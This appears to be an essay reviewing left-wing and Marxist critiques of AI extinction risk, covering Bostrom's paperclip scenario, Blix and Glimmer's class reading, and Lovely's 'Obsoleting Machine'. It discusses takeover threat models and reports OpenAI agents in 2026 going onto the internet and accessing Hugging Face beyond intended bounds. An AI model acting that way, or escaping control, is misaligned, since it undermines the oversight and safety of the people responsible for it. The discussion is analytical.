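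Anyone who decides by expected value will ignore past suffering, because no decision can change it, just as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. But the past also creates debts. If a man owes his neighbour £100 and gives it to a more effective charity instead, he may do more good, but the neighbour still has a legitimate complaint. A college that profited from slavery may likewise owe something to the descendants of the enslaved, whatever else it could do with the money. This is a good objection to treating longtermism as the whole of morality, but it is not a reason to fear extinction less, since extinction would leave nobody to pay the debt or remember slavery in Barbados.

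A planned economy can sacrifice the present to the future as easily as a capitalist one, though Benjamin linked the belief in progress to capitalism and Kessler repeats the point. *Philosophy Against the Present* cites Karl Popper, a fierce critic of Marx, who objected to making one generation suffer for the happiness of a later one. His objection applies to communists who defended famine as a necessary sacrifice for a classless society.

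### Mortality and care

In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) say that philosophers of existential risk never explain what they mean by "existential". These philosophers use the word for dangers to the existence of the whole species, whereas in existentialist philosophy it refers to the condition of a person who has to make sense of a life that will end.

Schuster and Woods take from Martin Heidegger the idea that people find themselves in a world already shared with others, rather than first existing alone and then deciding to care about others. On this view, things already matter to people in that world, partly because people know they will die. Schuster and Woods also take from Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon the point that gender and race expose people to different dangers. They therefore argue that reducing existential risk should begin with concrete suffering, such as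 that caused by colonialism or economic oppression.

Bostrom sees mortality as a problem for technology to solve. He hopes that people will become posthuman, with far longer lives and greater intelligence, and he fears that a catastrophe could permanently prevent this. Schuster and Woods conclude that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". They doubt that beings free of human frailty would still have anything recognisable as care.

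Schuster and Woods find an alternative in the work of Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's. In 1979 Jonas argued that technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of human life, and with it a new duty: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He saw no duty to perfect human beings or to abolish suffering. Schuster and Woods use Jonas against Bostrom's hopes for the posthuman, though they doubt that anyone should plan for all future time. Jonas's principle also gives people a reason to prevent extinction without having to believe in posthumans or estimate how many people might be born.

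Schuster and Woods discuss capitalism only briefly. They call the paperclip factory "a capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program a machine to make endless paperclips. Nobody would have to do so intentionally, since in Bostrom's story the programmers make a mistake. Like Chiang, they also say that the fantasy of endlessly expanding superintelligence copies the endless expansion of capital. Their stronger point is that capitalist companies carry out almost all near-term AI work and have no obligation to serve the public.

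Schuster and Woods's discussion of Ray Brassier, a philosopher with Marxist commitments, shows that opponents of capitalism can disagree about whether to accept mortality. Brassier thinks it is unreasonable to accept birth, suffering and death as fixed, and he wants people to redesign themselves in pursuit of a just society. Schuster and Woods warn that the necessary technologies "may evolve beyond human control", the same worry that defenders of AI safety have about superintelligence.

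Schuster and Woods recommend improving how people care for one another, and point out that care and cooperation have helped more people survive recent disasters such as Covid-19. This is sensible advice for any disaster that leaves survivors, but if a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to stop it beforehand.

### Habermas's tests for public warnings

The critics who draw on Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, examine public statements about AI and extinction. Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which speakers try to reach a shared understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way by means other than the better argument. A speaker who seeks understanding claims that each statement is true, sincere, and right by the norms that apply, and a listener can challenge any of these claims. In 2024 these critics argued that warnings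 of extinction by AI fail on all three.

They argue on philosophical grounds that the warnings are false. They say that people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence mistakenly believe that physics can explain the mind, and they compare this to explaining the 2008 financial crisis in terms of atoms. In their view, people understand things because they have bodies and share a life with others, whereas a language model calculates which words are likely to appear together. They conclude that AI cannot threaten humanity by itself, although people could endanger humanity by putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

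This argument does not answer Bostrom's, which is about skill at prediction and planning, not understanding or consciousness. A chess program can beat the world champion without being conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether today's AI agents understand anything, but the agents still carry out long tasks. The critics' example of the financial crisis counts against them, because bankers caused the crisis without having a theory of it, and engineers could likewise build a dangerous machine without being able to explain the mind.

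The critics are more convincing when they question the sincerity of people who warn of extinction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has issued such warnings while leading a company whose mission is to build the technology. He has publicly called for regulation, but OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. The critics suspect that such warnings attract investors. They also accuse the British government of mixed motives, because it told the United Nations about the danger while trying to make Britain an "AI superpower". But they admit that they cannot be sure of anyone's motives and that some of the people who issue warnings are sincere. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, have also signed warnings, and Altman's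 conduct is not evidence of their motives.

The critics question the rightness of Western companies and governments applying their own norms to a technology that affects everyone. For example, OpenAI used low-paid workers in Kenya to label data for ChatGPT, but people in poorer countries have little influence over how companies develop AI or who benefits from it. The critics trace this to a liberal tradition that protects each individual's right to pursue private gain in a market. This claim about capitalism concerns who controls AI and who profits from it. It doesn't address whether the warnings about extinction are true, which matters to the Kenyan workers as much as to anyone.

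### The catastrophe narrative in policy

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, worry in *AI going rogue?* that stories of AI catastrophe have already begun to shape policy. They cite the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in 2023. They also cite a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. In their view, these stories distract politicians from present problems, such as the power of the largest technology companies.

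These examples are weak evidence of distraction. The Californian bill would have placed new legal duties on the largest companies, and the state's governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to make the subject central to American policy, but they call him an accelerationist, and accelerationists want AI to advance faster with fewer restrictions. Britain is a better example, because in 2023 its government closed an independent advisory board on AI ethics and set up a task force on the most advanced systems, with staff from organisations concerned about extinction.

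The study reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, drawn from a September 2024 search of two large academic databases. It did not measure political influence. The papers contained many estimates of when an uncontrollable AI might arrive and how likely it was, but almost nothing on the chips, money and political decisions it would require. Most treated AI as an agent that grows more capable by itself. Marx would have recognised this as fetishism, since the growth depends on investors, engineers and governments. One of the few exceptions, a paper by Leggett, compares uncontrollable AI with the capitalist economy and describes the market as a machine with the "single, overarching goal of obtaining a return to capital".

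The finding may not hold for the whole field, because Bareis and colleagues' search left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. Several economists have also modelled the race between AI companies in detail. But the gap matters in the papers that have it, because a forecast that AI will escape human control by a certain date assumes that somebody will keep paying for larger data centres until then.

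### The case without future generations

Many defenders of AI safety expect the danger within the lifetimes of people now alive, so their case does not need longtermism. Bareis and colleagues criticize such forecasts, but their review cites a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. It also cites a paper by Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, when a child born in 2026 would be 74. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments try to prevent without counting people not yet born.

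The foundation with $1 billion can make the same comparison using only the 8 billion people alive today. Research would save more lives than bednets if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 40,000. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the low end of the range that heads of AI companies have given, the research would have to cut it by more than one part in 4,000.

That is a modest target, but it is more than a million times the reduction that a longtermist would need. A longtermist can justify spending on a very unlikely danger, while someone who counts only the living has to show that the danger is substantial and that the money would reduce it. Defenders who give up longtermism therefore rely much more on the technical argument, which most of these critics barely discuss.

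Giving up longtermism could also make people less cautious. In one version of Jones's model, people should accept an extinction risk of up to about 30% in return for infinite wealth and doubled lifespans. A longtermist who used Bostrom's estimate would refuse, because the expected loss would be 3,000 trillion future lives. Critics who want to stop AI companies from risking human extinction may find longtermists useful allies.

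Objections to posthuman ambitions, or to valuing people by their effect on later generations, do not apply to someone who fears that AI will kill people now living. Crary's complaint that worrying about extinction distracts from present suffering is also somewhat weaker against this fear, because the people climate change is harming would die too. But they need help now, and the people who divide money between climate change and AI risk are mostly not the ones suffering.

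The criticisms of power still apply almost entirely. Wealthy foundations can still decide, without answering to voters, which dangers researchers study. *Philosophy Against the Present* cites Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who want democratic limits on the field partly because few people share its leading thinkers' vision of the future. Company heads who warn of extinction and lobby against regulation still deserve distrust. The gap that Bareis and colleagues found becomes more serious, because a forecast of disaster within twenty years depends heavily on who will supply the chips, the electricity and the money.

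## Why We Fear AI: Blix and Glimmer's class reading of extinction stories

Critics of longtermism mostly ask why philosophers, donors and company heads warn of extinction. In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), Hagen Blix, a cognitive scientist who studies language, and Ingeborg Glimmer, a computer scientist who works in industry, focus more on the audience. They accept that warnings of doom can serve as marketing, but argue that this does not explain why people with nothing to sell find the story gripping.

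Blix and Glimmer start from Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are fears about capitalism. They try to explain why anyone would confuse the two, whereas Chiang explained only why technologists might. They argue that the same story frightens people of different classes for different reasons.

### A drive that belongs to nobody

The argument begins with climate change. People can now heat the whole planet and seem no longer able to stop. Blix and Glimmer compare this to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Goethe's poem and later a Disney cartoon, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop, and floods the house. Coal mines and oil wells seem just as unstoppable, but they operate only because people go to work there every day.

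Blix and Glimmer explain this by distinguishing a tool from capital. A village that owned an oil well as a tool could fill its tanks and stop pumping, but a company that owns the same well as capital has to keep pumping so that its investment keeps earning.

In Convergence Magazine's interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, Blix imagines that the chief executive of ExxonMobil reads about climate change and decides to leave the oil in the ground. Expected profits fall, the share price drops, and the shareholders appoint somebody who will pump it. Replacing the shareholders would not help, because those who sell in disgust sell to people who want the profit. From outside, it looks as though ExxonMobil wants the oil, even if nobody who works there does. This will, which Blix and Glimmer call "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's", is a modern version of Marx's automatic subject.

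Companies run oil wells for profit, not for the oil itself. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, they shut down wells that cost more to run than they earned.

### How capital acquires a voice

To explain why people would mistake this drive for the will of a machine, Blix and Glimmer combine two ideas about seeing a mind where there is none.

One idea in *Why We Fear AI* comes from the British cultural critic Mark Fisher, who argued that global capitalism has no centre and that people cannot really grasp this. Even someone who knows that nobody is in charge keeps feeling that somebody must be. Blix gives the example of passengers who blame the government when a railway gets worse after privatisation, although the government no longer runs it. He calls this incoherent, which is unfair to the passengers, since the government is responsible for having sold the railway. But people do often look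 for a culprit when prices rise or a factory closes, though sometimes there isn't one.

The other idea comes from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who argued that people cannot help imagining an author behind a text. A dinner guest who hears "Can you pass the salt?" understands it as a request, because listeners guess at what a speaker has in mind. Blix adds that someone who hears "I ate some of the cake" assumes that some is left. People draw these conclusions automatically, even when they are reading a chatbot's answer and know that a program produced it.

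According to Blix and Glimmer, people run the two illusions together. Technology has so far seemed to have a drive of its own only when used as capital, so people who imagine an autonomous machine give it that drive. A language model, unlike an oil well, can speak, so the drive now seems to have a voice. People then blame "superintelligence" for what the pursuit of profit does. Blix and Glimmer read the paperclip story as an industrial version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* that ought to remind people of a boardroom but instead makes them fear an intelligent tool. They are describing a form of naturalisation, in which people mistake capital's growth for a property of intelligence.

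Bostrom published the paperclip story in 2003, almost twenty years before ChatGPT, and the machine in it does not talk, so this account cannot explain the story's origin by pointing to talking machines. Talking machines might explain why the story spread from philosophy papers to newspapers, which is closer to what Blix and Glimmer want to know. But in the same years AI became far more capable and some of its most eminent researchers began to warn about it. Either development could have spread the story under any economic system.

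*The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is also much older than capitalism. Goethe took it from Lucian, a second-century Greek satirist, whose apprentice enchants a pestle. Many of Lucian's readers owned slaves, so the story may still owe something to class, but people evidently feared a servant that will not stop long before they depended on corporations like ExxonMobil.

Blix and Glimmer's idea of a "will without a willer" also helps those who fear AI extinction. Blix says that capitalism and language models have the same hole in the centre, where people project a person. But he also says that capital, which has no mind, is heating the planet against the wishes of many of the people involved. If so, lacking a mind does not make a language model safe, and a defender of AI safety could fairly use the phrase to describe Bostrom's machine. To show that the fear is misplaced, Blix and Glimmer would need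 to explain why an AI system could never steadily pursue a goal that its owners did not intend, which their account of how people imagine machines does not do.

### What the nightmare means to different people

Blix and Glimmer divide people into those who own assets that make them more money, such as companies, patents or machines, and those who work for a wage. A story about machines taking over may seem plausible to both groups, but for different reasons.

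Amazon uses software to score its warehouse workers from video of them putting goods on shelves. Blix points out that a human manager, who might have seemed kind or cruel, used to do this. Now workers can lose their jobs because a program gives them a low score. The program serves Amazon's interests and managers still receive its scores, but to the worker, a machine seems to be in charge. Stories about machines taking over exaggerate what this worker already experiences. Marxists call this experience alienation, in which things that workers have made come to have power over them.

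Owners have the opposite worry. In Blix and Glimmer's reading, a machine uprising may remind them of revolution, because the labour they command breaks free. Owners are also likely to feel the drive for profit as their own will, since it makes them rich. Blix suspects that many of them would prefer a habitable planet but cannot imagine giving up their wealth, so climate change seems inevitable to them. A story about an unstoppable machine likewise presents disaster as inevitable.

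Professionals and managers fear a fall in status. Blix and Glimmer compare the program that monitors Amazon's workers with a robot that could shelve goods. Monitoring ranks higher than shelving, but it was easier to automate, because shelving requires both knowing the rules and handling awkward objects in real time. They claim that the monitoring program, rather than the robot, reminds people of Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Professionals like to think they hold power over others because they are more intelligent. A program that takes over supervision threatens that belief, and Blix and Glimmer write that being treated like those at the bottom is "as scary as the thought of death".

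Blix and Glimmer call the economic threat behind this deskilling, by which they mean a loss of bargaining power rather than of ability. Blix gives the example of a machinist who earns $30 an hour and makes one metal part an hour. A better tool might double the machinist's output, which would cut the labour cost to $15 a part. A computer-controlled tool might instead let someone on $15 an hour make one part an hour. The labour cost per part is the same in both cases, but in the second the machinist has either lost the job or taken a large pay cut. The engineers who design such tools earn more for a while, until somebody automates their work too. In a passage that A Working Library quotes, Blix and Glimmer say that the famous engineer who does the work of ten is valuable to a company because it no longer pays the other nine.

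The warehouse example is the most persuasive because the machine's power over the worker is real. The explanation of professionals' fears fits less well with what they say. People who warn of extinction expect everyone to die, including warehouse workers. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and leaving Google when he began his public warnings in 2023, so he is unlikely to have been worried about his place in an office hierarchy. Blix and Glimmer could reply that they are explaining why his warnings appeal to younger professionals, which may be right, but this does not explain why Hinton gave them.

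### AI as enclosure

Blix and Glimmer also argue that AI encloses culture. Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land in England, which stopped villagers from grazing their animals there. Companies now collect nearly all the text they can find, including books, forum posts and Wikipedia articles, and use it to build models that they own and rent out. In Blix and Glimmer's view, this commodifies what people wrote for one another and hides the labour behind it, since nobody can trace a chatbot's answer to the people whose writing made it possible.

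Blix and Glimmer explain the fear of AI partly through enclosure. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Promises and perils*, they list it among the experiences that make stories about AI ring true, along with hidden labour, incomprehensible technology and the feeling that there is no alternative to capitalism. Under enclosure, people encounter their own culture as something that belongs to a company and talks back to them.

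The Marxist writer Nicolas Villarreal attacked the comparison in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025), a review of the book for the socialist magazine *Cosmonaut*. He objects that little has been fenced off, because the original texts usually remain available and anyone can download many of the models. Blix himself told Convergence Magazine that the internet still exists. Villarreal also thinks the left should not defer to intellectual property. Blix and Glimmer's *Response to Villarreal on AI* (2025) rejects this charge. They say they merely observed that companies collect text without caring whether anyone owns it, which is true and has led to many lawsuits.

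Villarreal is right about the enclosure analogy. A villager whose common became a sheep farm had nowhere to keep a cow, but an essayist whose work went into a model still has the essay, and so do its readers. The writer may have lost customers instead, because a company can now produce similar prose for almost nothing. That makes the writer more like Blix's machinist, whose knowledge became a feature of a tool that someone else owns. Enclosure could still happen later. If programmers take their questions to a chatbot instead of a public forum, the answers will be stored in a company's records, where nobody else can read them.

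Blix and Glimmer connect enclosure with the fact that people understand less and less about their tools. Anyone who can use a hammer knows how it works, but most people who send email don't know how a mail server works and trust that an expert does. With AI, Blix says, even the experts no longer know, so the only one left who might know is the machine itself, which can talk. People who have heard for decades that there is no alternative to the market may then feel that they have no alternative to doing what the machine wants.

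This is an ingenious explanation of why AI seems to have authority, but part of the ignorance has nothing to do with capitalism. A workers' cooperative that trained a neural network on the same texts couldn't read off what the network had learned either. Villarreal cites work by Anthropic to reply that researchers are making progress in understanding what happens inside these models. Defenders of AI safety share Blix's worry about this ignorance and want the research to succeed, because until it does, nobody can inspect a model and be sure what it will pursue.

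### Villarreal's defence of the argument's existence

Villarreal recommends the book and thinks it is probably as good as this kind of left-wing theory gets. He is frustrated that Blix and Glimmer apply familiar ideas to AI without asking how AI might be different.

Villarreal first disputes the claim that owners must obey capital. He thinks capitalists can defy its logic, and have done so since about 1979 by investing less in production. He argues that heavy investment pushes down the rate of profit. If a factory worth £1,000 earns £100 a year, the return is 10%. If its owners spend another £1,000 on machines and profits rise only to £150, the return falls to 7.5%. They may prefer to take the £100 each year and let the factory age. Marx's capitalist would fear that a competitor might buy the machines and undercut him. Villarreal thinks that where competition is weak, capitalists can decide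 together not to invest, and that they have let industry decay to preserve themselves as a class.

Blix and Glimmer respond that they follow Marx on this point and that a letter cannot settle it. The disagreement is smaller than either side suggests. Owners who take the £100 stop expanding production but still seek profit. Villarreal's exception also doesn't seem to cover AI companies at present, since they compete fiercely and build data centres as fast as they can. But if a small group of owners can agree to hold back, then the drive is partly theirs. ExxonMobil's lone dissenter would lose the job, but the heads of half a dozen AI companies might keep theirs if they slowed down together, and they deserve more of the blame if they never try.

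Villarreal also finds chatbots more useful to workers than Blix and Glimmer do. With a chatbot's help, he took a few days to write a program that turns web pages into e-books, using a programming language he barely knew. Blix and Glimmer call this optimism "pure ideology" and say he has confused skill with the price of skill. Scribes once earned higher wages because they could read and write, but employers stopped paying extra for literacy when everybody learned. Blix and Glimmer are right about wages, but mass literacy also let workers read contracts, newspapers and Marx, which is close to what Villarreal has in mind when he says AI could help workers as political agents.

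Villarreal's most damaging objection is that Blix and Glimmer never take seriously the "whole library's worth of videos and essays" in which people who warn about runaway AI explain why they expect it. He adds that the movement began almost twenty years earlier among socially isolated teenagers on forums such as LessWrong, not among upper-middle-class strivers in Silicon Valley. His account is partial, since Bostrom was already writing about the danger at Oxford. Still, it shows how easily a critic can pick the wrong social group when explaining a belief without examining the reasons people give for it.

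In their letter, Blix and Glimmer answer Villarreal on profits, property and wages, but not on this point. They could explain why the extinction stories resonate without settling whether the stories are true, but they also call the blame placed on superintelligence a false identification and say that the stories do not ring true because AI "is poised to hunt all of us down". Blix warns that people who accept the billionaires' version may end up fighting windmills. To know that the threat is imaginary, one has to engage with instrumental convergence and the difficulty of specifying a goal.

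### How to find out whether they are right

Blix and Glimmer describe their main idea as a suspicion that deserves to be tested, but it is currently hard to see what could count against it. They can attribute warehouse workers' fear of a takeover to alienation, professionals' fear to dread of demotion, and owners' fear to thoughts of revolution. If owners are calm, Blix and Glimmer can say it is because they have identified with capital. Because the idea can explain every possible response, observing any one of them does not support it.

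The Amazon example could be turned into a test. Suppose a company introduces automated scoring in 50 of its 100 warehouses, chosen at random, and researchers ask workers in all 100, before and after, how likely they think it is that machines will one day rule people. If Blix and Glimmer are right, that belief should rise more in the warehouses with scoring. If it rises by the same amount everywhere, the news is a more likely cause than the scoring.

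The claim about language needs a different experiment. Researchers could tell one group about a system that talks to people and another group about an equally powerful system that silently runs factories. Blix and Glimmer would expect the first group to be more afraid and readier to imagine that the system has plans of its own. Villarreal's prediction differs because he thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose. He points to the anxious comments under videos of Boston Dynamics' robots, which are agile but do not speak. YouTube comments are poor evidence about the public at large, but they are some evidence of what frightens people, and Blix and Glimmer need more evidence of that kind.

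A third study would compare how much class and the argument for extinction risk each contribute to people's fear. If people with secure jobs and savings become as worried as everyone else after hearing the argument, then it accounts for much of the fear.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, cite a study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. This is some evidence that people dislike AI when it threatens their work, which supports the part of Blix and Glimmer's book about deskilling. It doesn't show that these artists find extinction stories convincing, since they already have reason to dislike AI for imitating their pictures and lowering their fees.

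Even if all of these tests supported Blix and Glimmer, they would show only that experience of capitalism makes people more receptive to the extinction story, not whether AI could cause extinction.

### Anger at AI as a form of reification

Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix make a similar accusation against people who hate AI. Their November 2026 paper takes its title from graffiti like the examples they photographed in Montréal. They argue that "AI" is a loose label for many different things, including chatbots, small programs that look for tumours, data centres, and superintelligent machines that nobody has built, and that people who curse "AI" treat all of these as a single agent with a will of its own. Luccioni and LaCroix call this reification, which means mistaking a set of social arrangements for a thing. It is close to what Marx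 called fetishism.

Blix and Glimmer think that portraying AI as one enormous force helps the companies that make it, because the companies look powerful and the people who run them look less responsible. Marx had a related complaint about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He wrote that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from the way capital employs it.

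Luccioni and LaCroix give an example of how a vague word can do harm. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would burn much more fossil fuel over the next few years, but that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs most useful to climate science are generally small ones that make predictions. The data centres are for large language models, which use far more energy and have done little for the climate. Because both are called AI, people can use the benefits of the small programs to excuse the pollution from large language models.

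They are less convincing about autonomy. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI went onto the internet and accessed Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the technology. But both descriptions can be true. When a dog slips its lead and bites a child, the owner is liable, even though the dog did something the owner had not intended. Defenders of AI safety have good reason to want courts to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents and engineers to investigate why the agents behaved as they did.

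Luccioni and LaCroix also describe the reaction to AI as a moral panic, a term sociologists use for public outrage far greater than the harm that prompted it. That assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because judging fear of extinction excessive requires an estimate of the danger. The vagueness of "AI" also doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which concerns a system with particular properties. An argument that no such system is possible would have to come from engineering or philosophy.

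Blix is more cautious about dismissing claims about AI as hype, because a machine can be dangerous without being intelligent if the people using it do not mind its mistakes. He says the US State Department uses a language model to scan foreign students' social media for posts about Palestine. A critic could call the model overrated because it will misread many posts, but students it wrongly flags may still lose their visas, and others will censor themselves more because they cannot tell what it will flag.

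Luccioni and LaCroix offer little evidence that protests against AI strengthen the companies. They report that San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction amid public opposition, which the companies almost certainly did not want. In April 2026 the AI Skeptics Reading Group sent subscribers an email, *Why We Fear AI, a conversation with Hagen Blix (and stickers)* (2026), inviting them to discuss the book with Blix and offering them stickers that read "Destroy AI". The email described AI as a weapon that managers use to make people accept lower wages. People who use a crude slogan can still have a specific target, and the email said that the first stickers would go to campaigners against a data centre in Michigan.

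## An economy that no longer needs human labour

Blix and Glimmer use workers' loss of bargaining power to explain why extinction stories seem believable. Other writers think the same loss could cause a real catastrophe, even if no machine rebels. In their forecasts, companies keep replacing people because it is profitable, until the economy can run without human workers and nobody with power has much reason to look after them. Some Marxists reached this forecast through *Capital*, and some AI safety researchers reached a very similar one without drawing on the book.

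### AI as a weapon against workers

The Marxist version appears in *Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. The title comes from a line by Marx, "an inhuman power rules over everything". Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that this power is the market.

Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, describes the book's disagreements with two groups on the left. One group points to the badly paid people who label data behind the scenes, and concludes that much automation is a sham. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors agree that employers use talk of automation to frighten workers, but think this group underrates what the machines can do. The other group, whose views appear in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, hopes to take over the machines and free everyone from work. Dyer-Witheford replies that the machines now under development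 increase capital's command over workers and its ability to do without them.

The book predicts that AI will become part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Most businesses would then rent their "means of cognition" from a few giant companies. Even the people who build the systems, including data cleaners and data scientists, may be training their own replacements.

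Dyer-Witheford sees AI as the latest stage of a decades-old offensive against organised labour. A strike works because the employer loses output. If 100 people pack 10,000 parcels a day, a strike stops all 10,000, but once robots pack 8,000 of them, it stops only 2,000. Automation can also strengthen workers for a while. If the robots still need 20 people to load the lorries, those 20 can stop everything, and they may be able to demand more than the 100 packers could. The argument therefore depends on machines taking over almost every step.

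Dyer-Witheford expects a "slow tsunami" in which most people still have jobs but their work matters less and less to production, which would leave "a labor force without force". He compares it to a reversal of the process by which capital drove people off the land and into factories, as capital would gradually discard the workforce it spent centuries gathering.

### Can a machine create value?

Marx's theory seems to rule out an economy that no longer needs human labour. He held that only living labour creates new value. A machine, which he called "dead labour", passes its own value on to its products. An oven that costs £10,000 and bakes 100,000 loaves before it wears out adds only 10p of value to each loaf.

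In *The Gamble*, an essay for the left-wing group Plan C, Krist WM uses the example of a bakery to show how machines can still raise profits. Sam owns the bakery and employs Jordan, who works ten hours a day. Five hours cover Jordan's wage and the other five produce Sam's profit. When Sam buys a dough mixer, Jordan's output doubles from 100 loaves a day to 200. The other bakeries don't have one yet, so the price of bread stays the same and Sam makes an extra profit. That extra profit disappears once his rivals have mixers too and the price falls.

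Suppose that Sam automates the whole bakery and dismisses Jordan. His profits rise until every other bakery does the same, and then the price of bread falls towards the cost of flour, electricity and replacing worn-out ovens. On Marx's theory, no unpaid labour remains for anyone to profit from. If the same thing happened in every industry, capitalists would have eliminated the source of their own profit. A Marxist who believes that only people create value might therefore expect full automation to end capitalism before it could cause human extinction.

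*Inhuman Power* challenges this reassuring conclusion. Dyer-Witheford says Marx could treat machines as a supplement to human effort because he never saw even an early mechanical computer. According to Khreiche, the book draws on animal studies to question Marx's assumptions about what makes humans special, and cites AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as evidence that creativity is not unique to humans. If a machine could do everything that makes human labour valuable to capital, the distinction between living and dead labour would collapse. Humanity might then become "outdated hardware" that capital no longer needs to run on.

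Intelligence alone may not be enough to make a machine a source of value in Marx's sense. Jordan also differs from the oven in his legal and economic position. He owns his capacity to work, sells it by the day and has to live on the wage. A farmer who buys a horse owns all its work from the start, however clever the horse is. A company that owns an AI likewise owns all its work, and the AI would have to own itself and sell its time to be in Jordan's position.

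Marx's theory of value bears on how long capitalism could survive without workers, but the answer makes little difference to people who live on wages. A company whose robots dig ore to build more robots could earn money from owning the mine, even if the robots' work created no value in Marx's sense. And if automation did eventually destroy profit, millions of people could lose their incomes in the decades before that happened.

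### Nick Land's welcome

*Inhuman Power* challenges several writers, including Nick Land, a British philosopher who has described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that is assembling itself. The title of his 2014 text, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, which Khreiche calls controversial, sums up the idea ("teleological" means directed towards an end). Stross said that corporations are already slow AIs, while Land thinks that capitalism as a whole has been developing into a fast one, using human beings as its material.

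Land's forecast is close to that of *Inhuman Power*, but he does not object to the outcome. He also takes literally Marx's description of capital as an "automatic subject", which Marx meant partly as mockery. In Marx's account, capital's apparent will comes from its owner, while Land's account does not require owners and treats the apparent purpose as capital's own.

Land's story is an extreme case of naturalisation, since it presents the investment decisions of a few companies as the direction of history. For two centuries, competition rewarded whoever produced more cheaply, which often meant hiring more people, and it now rewards companies that build AI. This pattern can be explained without a hidden destination, and without one the outcome depends on what people reward from now on. Even if Land's forecast were right, it would not justify his attitude, because expecting an outcome is not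 a reason to side with it.

Others share Land's calm. According to the American journalist Garrison Lovely, Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which machines learn from rewards, has said that "we should not resist succession".

### Lovely's case to the left

Lovely opened his article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* with these two men. He wrote it, as the early 2024 cover story of the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, to persuade socialists to take the danger of extinction seriously. Friends on the left told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence. This did not reassure him, because capitalist companies were building the AI kind.

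Lovely argued that even an obedient AI as capable as a person would be the worker capitalists dream of, since it would need no wages or breaks and would never join a union. Its value to them would also make it hard to switch off. He thought an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange.

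Lovely summed up the conflict as capitalism versus humanity, and some readers objected. In 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its GDP on research than the United States did, and its safety record includes Chernobyl and an anthrax leak from a weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Lovely answered that he was describing the world as it is, in which the leading laboratories are all corporations. He added that a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, so it has less reason than a company to replace workers as fast as it can. His answer is good on jobs but less convincing on weapons, where secrecy protects a government from public opinion.

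### A machine that produces labour

Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) starts from the AI companies' own stated aims. OpenAI's charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that works largely on its own and "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Lovely takes this definition literally. He proposes that people think of AGI as a machine that produces labour, as other machines produce goods, rather than as a new kind of brain. He calls it the Obsoleting Machine. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) is Christopher Webb's review of the book, although the page carries Lovely's byline.

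Earlier machines still needed workers to run them. A mill owner who doubles the number of looms has to find more weavers, and if other owners are expanding too, competition for weavers raises wages. Growing capital has therefore required more workers, and in good years owners have had to pay them better. If a machine could do the weaver's work as well, the owner could expand by buying only machines. Webb describes this as turning capital into labour, which would remove one of the last limits on capital.

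OpenAI defines AGI in commercial terms. The definition does not mention what the system pursues or whether anyone can control it, so the danger of obsolescence doesn't depend on misalignment. An AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still leave most people without a living. But the definition covers only "most" work, which is too little to support Lovely's argument. If machines did 60% of today's work, people could move into the other 40% and into new jobs, as they have done before. They would become obsolete only if machines also did the remaining work and the new work more cheaply.

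Webb uses the experience of a friend, a software engineer, to illustrate what the early stages feel like. Whenever a difficult problem holds up the team, somebody asks him why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI, which usually produces an impressive solution within minutes. He still has his job, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. Dyer-Witheford predicted this powerlessness without joblessness, though one office is weak evidence about the whole economy.

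Lovely sorts the people who argue about AI into three camps. Worriers, who include most defenders of AI safety, think AGI is possible and probably disastrous. Accelerationists think it is possible and want it quickly. Critics, such as Emily Bender, doubt that it is possible. Their alliances are unstable because worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, while critics and accelerationists agree that hypothetical catastrophes should not determine today's laws.

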